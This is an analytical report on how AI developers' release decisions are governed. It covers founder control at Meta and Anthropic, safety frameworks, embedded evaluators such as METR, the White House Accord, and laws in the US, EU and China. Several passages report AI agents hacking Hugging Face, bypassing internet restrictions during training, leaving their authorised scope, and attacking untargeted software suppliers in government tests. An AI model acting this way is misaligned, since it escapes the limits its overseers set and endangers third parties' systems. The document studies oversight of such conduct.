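Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta is the best-known example of founder control at an AI developer. He is chairman and chief executive, and his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the stock. Meta's directors can question him, but they cannot block him for long because he can replace any of them. No other shareholder or director could have stopped him from publishing the weights of Meta's Llama models if he was determined to do so.

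Anthropic's founders have a similar majority with a smaller stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million Class A shares for each of the seven founders, including some options and other rights. Their combined shares are roughly a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figure that 847 million shares are about 5%. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can usually decide. If they cannot form a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A stockholders. The founders lose this control some time after fewer than three of them remain. The trust keeps its right to elect most of the board.

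The founders of Anthropic have less power over their board than Zuckerberg has over Meta's, because they elect only the directors the trust does not choose and no founder can decide alone. In both companies, however, the special shares protect the people in charge from investors without protecting the public from their decisions. A founder can hold back a dangerous model that investors want to sell, but can also release one that investors are worried about.

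In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Those shareholders might have had more success if Meta had an ordinary voting share structure.

### Meta's Oversight Board

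Meta has also created a body, the Oversight Board, that can overrule Zuckerberg, but only on decisions about posts. The Board began hearing cases in 2020, and its members are lawyers, academics, journalists and other outsiders. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can appeal to it after Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one. The Board chooses a small number of these appeals and publishes a decision on each, with its reasons. Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law.

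The best-known case before Meta's Oversight Board concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. The Board upheld the suspension but objected that Meta's rules did not provide for an indefinite one. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Meta chose a two-year suspension.

The Board's recommendations on general policy are only advisory. Meta must reply to them publicly but can reject them. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme. The Board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its normal procedure, but Meta did not restore the programme.

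Meta's Oversight Board has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model. In 2024, it decided two cases about sexually explicit AI-generated images of female public figures. It could require Meta to take such images down, but it could not require any company to withdraw the model that produced them.

Meta's Oversight Board is useful mainly as a precedent for a body that would rule on AI releases. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust and cannot dismiss members for unwelcome rulings. A developer could fund a panel on releases in the same way. But Meta's willingness to obey the Board on posts is weak evidence that it would obey a similar body on releases, because restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a flagship model could cost a developer billions.

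### Do internal bodies drift towards investors?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that companies founded for a social purpose tend to prioritise profit more over time, and that neither OpenAI's structure nor Anthropic's reliably prevents this. OpenAI's history supports the argument. The company started as a charity, then offered investors capped returns, and now offers uncapped ones.

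Financial commitments add to the pressure from votes. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. At the end of June, the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. A company with such bills has to keep selling new models, whoever chooses its directors. The trustees may have no shares, but they know that a long delay could put the company at risk.

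There is some evidence, however, that investors will tolerate a delay for safety. Soon after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, according to the Associated Press. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because the announcement came with a long essay on regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, and six weeks is only a modest test of investors' tolerance. The decision was also the chief executive's, and nothing in the AP report suggests that the trust or the board forced it on him.

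OpenAI's staff defeated its board, although Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to quit credible, and many of them owned shares. It may therefore be too narrow to say that internal bodies drift towards investors. They seem to give way to whoever the company cannot do without, which may be investors, researchers, a cloud supplier or a popular chief executive. Protecting directors from stockholders addresses only the pressure from investors.

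Defenders of internal checks reply that insiders have information nobody else has. A board committee can see test results before a release, question the engineers in confidence and act the same day, without publishing anything that would help an attacker. A regulator may need months to learn as much. This is a good reason for having a strong board as well as outside checks. But directors learn most of what they know from the executives they are supposed to restrain, as the ChatGPT launch shows. One of the conditions on OpenAI addresses this by giving the committee's chair the right to attend the company's board meetings and see the directors' information about safety, though he still depends on managers to give the board the right information.

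### Independence and the right to contest

The five questions give different results for the three bodies:

| Question | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a prior rule? | Yes for its powers, but OpenAI writes the risk thresholds | Partly; the charter is public, but Anthropic long kept the trust agreement private | Yes, a charter and Meta's content rules |
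| Must it publish reasons? | No | No | Yes |
| Is it independent? | Partly; most members have also been company directors | Mostly, unless founders and staff combine against it | Mostly, although Meta provides the money |
| Can affected people contest? | No | No | Users can, about posts |
| Can it stop or reverse a release? | It can stop one | Only through the directors it elects | No |

Trustees who choose their own successors are more independent because they don't depend on the chief executive for their seats. But this arrangement also means that nobody outside the trust can replace them. On Pettit's 2012 account, they would be a second group of strangers with power over the hospital patient, even if they protect her interests better than the executives would.

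The law gives little help to a hospital patient affected by an AI company's deployment decision. Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to outsiders simply because a decision affects them. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance the interests at stake, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on the day Amodei announced the delay, $2 million would buy about 19,000 shares. An investor with that many could sue on the grounds that the directors gave too little weight to patients' interests. A patient affected by an OpenAI decision could complain to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, but would need one of them to take up the complaint.

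## Developers' own safety rules and outside inspectors

A director who wanted to stop a release would need some standard to judge it by, and at most frontier developers that standard is the company's own safety framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to each publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, so it is not a neutral observer.

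### From threshold to consequence

In a framework, a company chooses a danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it would consider a model dangerous. It tests each new model and promises that if one crosses the threshold, it will add safeguards or, if it cannot, hold the model back.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each danger. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so a model can cross the threshold even if a rival already sells one that is just as dangerous. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert create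 a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The company makes every judgement in this chain, including what "sufficiently" means. The tests can also mislead, because a model may do badly when the testers have not tried hard to bring out its abilities. METR compared what the twelve companies had promised:

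| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies had provided for changing their rules, but three had named no circumstances in which they would halt a deployment.

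### A promise its author can amend

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a ruler is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any that trouble him, and that someone obliged only to himself is not really obliged. An ordinary promise is different because only the person who received it can waive it. A developer makes its safety framework for the public at large, so unless a law requires the company to follow it, nobody in particular can hold the company to it.

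Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relied instead on published roadmaps for the company's safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

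Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer study the most advanced models. The unilateralist's curse gives this argument some support, because one company's restraint achieves little when any rival can release a similar model.

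Critics have two replies. The first is that a company in a close race will seldom have a significant lead, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, similarly argues that Anthropic would never have to keep its later pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because at least one rival would always refuse. The second reply, made by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic helps create the competition it cites, because racing to build more powerful AI induces others to race as well.

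Anthropic's argument is a reason to think a lone pause might do little good, but it doesn't account for what had changed since the company made its original pledge in 2023. Anthropic already had competitors then, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it despite competition. OpenAI has a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it must acknowledge the change publicly.

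A company could make its rules harder to amend without giving up the right to amend them. It could announce changes months in advance, or apply the old rules to any model already in training, so that it could not move a threshold after seeing the test results. Lovett would count this as progress. But the company could repeal these restrictions too, unless someone outside it could enforce them.

### Models held back in 2026

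Developers held models back in 2026, whether or not a binding rule required it. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On September 20, another of its agents bypassed restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

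OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is a serious failing in an agent that can act on other people's computers.

OpenAI based this decision on its own tests. There is no public evidence that its safety committee used its veto. The US government might have been able to block the model with the export controls it had used against Anthropic in June, but the reports mention no such order. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have had the power to make the company release the model.

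On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay.

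Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied in January.

These steps took time, and Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

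The delay was nevertheless a unilateral decision, and outsiders have little evidence for judging it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The hold on releases also began after the company had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

The best evidence that the delay was real is Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company told investors in October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That legal risk gave investors better assurance than the public had. But the prospectus described a decision Anthropic had already made, and did not require the company to make a similar one in the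 future.

In the same announcement, Amodei said Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This restricts internal deployment, which outsiders can rarely observe. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and wants Congress to require one of 60 to 90 days. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Some projects could plausibly count as either safety or capabilities research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

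In December, DeepSeek set conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. A company that publishes its weights needs such conditions more than one that sells access, because it cannot correct a mistake after publication. DeepSeek's conditions have the same weakness as the American frameworks if the company alone judges whether a model meets them and can rewrite them.

### The power to see and the power to stop

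Outside inspectors can check whether a company is doing what it claims, which helps with part of this problem. How much they can achieve depends on what they can examine, whether they may publish their findings, and whether they can block a release.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, before OpenAI released it. With OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off, Astra attacked software suppliers it had not been told to target in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). The public version has its filters on, so it may well behave better.

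The institute reported these results on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen them earlier and improved its safeguards, which would be a useful result of advisory testing. But the institute could not have stopped the release if OpenAI had ignored its findings, and the public learned of them too late to object before the release.

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. On September 12, Amodei promised that Anthropic would go further by admitting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

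Six METR employees had started work at Anthropic by October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. The six have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined cuts, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was cut.

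Other evaluators have weaker rights, because Anthropic has created three tiers of access:

| Evaluator | Access | May it publish? | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release | It has published results, in Astra's case after release | No |
| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | A narrow question, such as one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval | No |
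| Anthropic's second tier | More information than the first tier | Yes, apart from cuts it can challenge | No |
| Anthropic's third tier, METR | Similar to an employee's | Yes, apart from cuts it can challenge | No |

The right to publish was hard to obtain. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The fear is reasonable, since the same evaluators may also work for competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. But a detail about how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous, so a company with the power to require cuts could keep that evidence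 from being published.

Independence is a harder requirement to meet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, is less clearly independent. The two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to a deal to develop safeguards, so Accenture would have something to lose by publishing a damaging report.

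Even METR needs Anthropic's permission for access. Anthropic chose METR, and an evaluator that expects to need access again next year may hesitate to criticize the company harshly. METR's right to publish without approval reduces this worry, because outsiders would notice if Anthropic expelled the team after a critical report.

Six people also cannot read everything. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Bank examiners also report to an authority that can give the bank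 orders, whereas METR can only inform the company and the public.

Embedded evaluators can still help hold developers to their promises. For example, they may be able to tell whether Anthropic's delayed training run really waited until January, which readers of Amodei's essay cannot check. If they found that it had not, journalists, investors and legislators would have reliable evidence. That prospect would give Anthropic more reason to keep its promise, provided METR could publish promptly. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

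### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensure that it does not hack other systems in unintended ways.
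- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, had all already published safety frameworks. Microsoft has one too, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

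The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own inspector, and two companies could pass audits after very different tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

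None of the four layers names a result that would prevent a release or requires the company to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee. A patient worried about her hospital's software would gain no right to see a report or challenge one. The accord does, however, put the same four commitments in front of six boards, and a director who wants an outside audit can now point out that one of the company's own leaders signed up to it.

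### Publicity against competition

Amodei thinks voluntary promises can spread through an industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Frontier researchers are scarce, so recruitment is a plausible source of pressure, although the only evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz suggests that some candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want Anthropic to hire them.

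The spread of outside evaluation gives Amodei some support. Within three weeks of his promise to admit embedded evaluators, five other companies had agreed in the White House Accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But the accord is weaker than his promise because it does not require access like an employee's. Tom's Hardware also reported in mid-October that OpenAI had yet to present its plan for embedded evaluators.

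But competition has discouraged more expensive promises. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because its rivals might not stop. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying its next one. Publicity seems better at getting companies to accept inspectors, who cost little, than at getting them to promise in advance to pause.

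A defender of voluntary restraint could answer that companies did stop in 2026, and that their conduct matters more than their promises. Anthropic presented its training delay as voluntary, and its framework had not required it to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April. A company that exceeds its promises is better for the public than one that only just keeps them. But such restraint depends entirely on the company's will, which is what republicans object to, and it gives rivals no rule they could agree to follow.

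Whether a good reputation can make up for holding back models depends partly on how long developers would have to wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei believes that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable and that companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough. If Amodei is right, a series of short delays might be enough, and recruits and customers might reward the companies that accept them. If Lifland is right, a developer would have to give up several years of new models while paying for computers it had already ordered, and a good reputation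 would not bring in enough money to cover the losses.

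## Regulators that can block or withdraw a model

A law could spare a careful developer some of these losses by making its competitors wait too. Companies that paused because the law required it would also be safe from the competition-law claims they would risk by agreeing to pause together.

How far a law constrains deployment decisions depends on what it lets officials do, and when. Under a disclosure law, a developer must publish its safety rules and test results but can release whatever it likes. A stricter law requires outsiders to test each model before release but doesn't let them block the release. Under a licensing law, the developer can't release a model until an authority approves it. The last kind of law lets a developer release a model without permission but allows an authority to make it restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

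### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

American states have chosen to require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

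A developer that violates its own framework now breaks the law, which partly solves the problem of companies being bound only by their own promises. But the developer can still rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. That is a reasonable first step, and Singer and colleagues want others to follow. However, SB 53 gives officials no power to keep a model off the market, even when a company's report shows them that it is dangerous.

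New York's legislature came closer to creating a veto in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would not have needed a licence, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

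Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The final text, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, omits the ban and closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them, but caps fines at $1 million and $3 million. The ban would have given a judge grounds to stop a release, which the final text does not, though developers might not have known what "unreasonable" meant until a court ruled.

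Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Singer and colleagues describe as similar to California's law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups all three laws as transparency legislation and contrasts them with the binding regulation he now wants, which would let a government block a model.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They presumptively cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to take a developer through the following steps:

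1. **Information request (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and other information. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", meaning talks with the developer.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through an interface or by other means, including the source code. An alert from the Commission's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation.
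3. **Required measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties. If the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, it can also tell the developer to reduce the risk. A developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding.
4. **Restriction or recall (Article 93).** The Commission can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
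5. **Fine (Article 101).** A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a required measure faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply.
6. **Appeal.** The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

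Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, but a developer with €50 billion in turnover could be fined €1.5 billion for ignoring a request. The Commission can use this power to have a model withdrawn, but developers do not need its approval before launching one.

Developers can contest the Commission's case at several stages, but people at risk have fewer rights. A patient in Lisbon can complain to a national authority, but that authority cannot itself enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If the Commission decided not to act, she would find it hard to convince an EU court that she was entitled to challenge that decision.

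It is too early to judge how readily the Commission will use these powers. By the start of December 2026 it had held them for only four months, and a case that went through every step could take much longer. But some evidence already suggests that the Commission may not hear about all the incidents it would need to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two incidents from earlier in 2026. OpenAI did not report the first, which involved the software package site RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the second, a breach of an Australian government health portal.

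The Institute attributes this partly to uncertainty about what developers have to report. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI agent that breaks into a computer system without doing lasting damage may fall outside the definition, even though the break-in could be the best warning the Commission will get. The Institute would interpret the reporting duty more broadly, in line with the duty's purpose, and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Both incidents happened before August, at a time when the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report.

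### China's filing before launch

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The company tests its model and applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. The procedure is legally a filing, but a company that launches without it risks an order to suspend the service.

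Under official technical guidance from February 2024, the company needs a test bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of business ethics. Testers sample at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of questions it should not answer.

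The regulator had recorded 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later, which shows that Chinese officials can check hundreds of services a year before launch. Such checks may still miss the most dangerous models, because the guidance mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users. A model could answer every political question to the regulator's satisfaction and still be able to break into a hospital's computers. The totals also exclude failed applications, so they can't be used to work out how often the regulator has stopped a launch.

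### Proposals in Washington

No US federal statute requires frontier developers to submit their models for testing. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But the order also called for a government benchmark to determine when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would also need.

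The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress argues that reviews have been voluntary "in name only" since the government used export controls against Anthropic in June.

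In June, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed mandatory testing but disagreed about who should make the final decision on releasing a model. OpenAI published its plan, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", on June 2. Khan (2026) examines it clause by clause in an annotated edition of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline.

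OpenAI's plan states that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules, yet it leaves each deployment decision with the developer. Khan concludes that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission does not really control whether a model is released. She recognises that avoiding a single government censor between a company and its public is a legitimate reason for this choice. But disclosure and liability work poorly against catastrophes because neither can undo one.

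Amodei's June essay compares AI models to aircraft and calls for government power to block or reverse their release. A government agency or licensed private testers would examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or deter deployment only on these grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework would also let an agency withdraw a model already in use.

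These limits would partly satisfy Lovett, because the grounds for a refusal would be public and narrow. The essay is vaguer about what the protection against arbitrary decisions would involve. One possibility is an appeal to a court with a short deadline.

On November 30, Amodei went further in his second essay on pacing AI. His plan would require developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. According to Freedom Bunker, the plan also includes the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend that wait.

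The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has working tests, there could be a period with no effective rules. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees, except for a very narrow exemption for matters the federal law already covers.

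The bills in Congress vary more widely. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes incident reporting and, by Khan's estimate, about $100 million a year for CAISI. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would ban developers of very large models from deploying them without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei has endorsed three other bills, which deal with chips and chipmaking equipment rather than model releases.

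Another idea is an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and can expel them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in the summer, and Altman, Musk and Nadella praised it, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency that also dealt with competition and data protection. An industry body could hire specialists quickly, but its independence would depend on whether the developers chose its leaders.

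| Law or proposal | Main design | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Disclosure | None |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Ban without a licence | A court could have stopped it |
| EU AI Act | Withdrawal after release | The Commission can restrict or recall |
| China's filing rules | Licence before release, in practice | The regulator can refuse or suspend |
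| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary testing | None under the order itself |
| OpenAI's plan | Mandatory testing without a veto | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Mandatory testing | Blocks developers that do not take part |
| Amodei's proposals | Mandatory testing with a veto, and withdrawal | The government could block or reverse |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban | Would outlaw some models altogether |

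Federal legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a new bill. Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

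### Internal use

Most of these rules apply when a model reaches the public, although its developer may have been using it internally for months by then. California is a partial exception. Large developers there must cover internal use in their frameworks and, normally every three months, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from that use. The public does not see these summaries, and the office cannot order a company to stop using a model.

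China's rules do not cover a model that a company keeps to itself. European law is less clear. An explanatory passage in the AI Act suggests that its duties do not apply to a model used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own systems. The European Commission could plausibly argue that such use is essential to the company's products, but a developer could answer that it is ordinary research.

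Internal use matters partly because it can speed up development of the next model. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a regulator examines only public releases, the developer may already have used the model under review to build a more capable one.

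Amodei's waiting period would address this directly, but it would still let a developer use the new model for other internal work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The hash would stop the developer from testing one version and deploying another. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a named version early, for example to repair damage another model was causing.

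An auditor would still need to know whether the company was obeying the rule. People outside the company can't see when an engineer asks an unapproved model for help, so a law like this would probably depend on embedded evaluators, access to the company's computer logs, and protection for employees who report violations.

### Open weights and developers abroad

The main limit on a regulator's power to withdraw a model is that developers can release its weights openly. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so the Commission could order a developer to recall a dangerous open-weight model. But the order would not remove copies already downloaded, and European law does not require developers to get the Commission's permission before publishing a model.

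OpenAI's plan has a similar gap. Khan points out that a developer cannot observe how people use downloaded weights, so it cannot report most incidents. A licence like the one Amodei proposes is better suited to open weights because an agency could examine the model before publication. The agency would have to test the model without its safeguards, because users can remove them.

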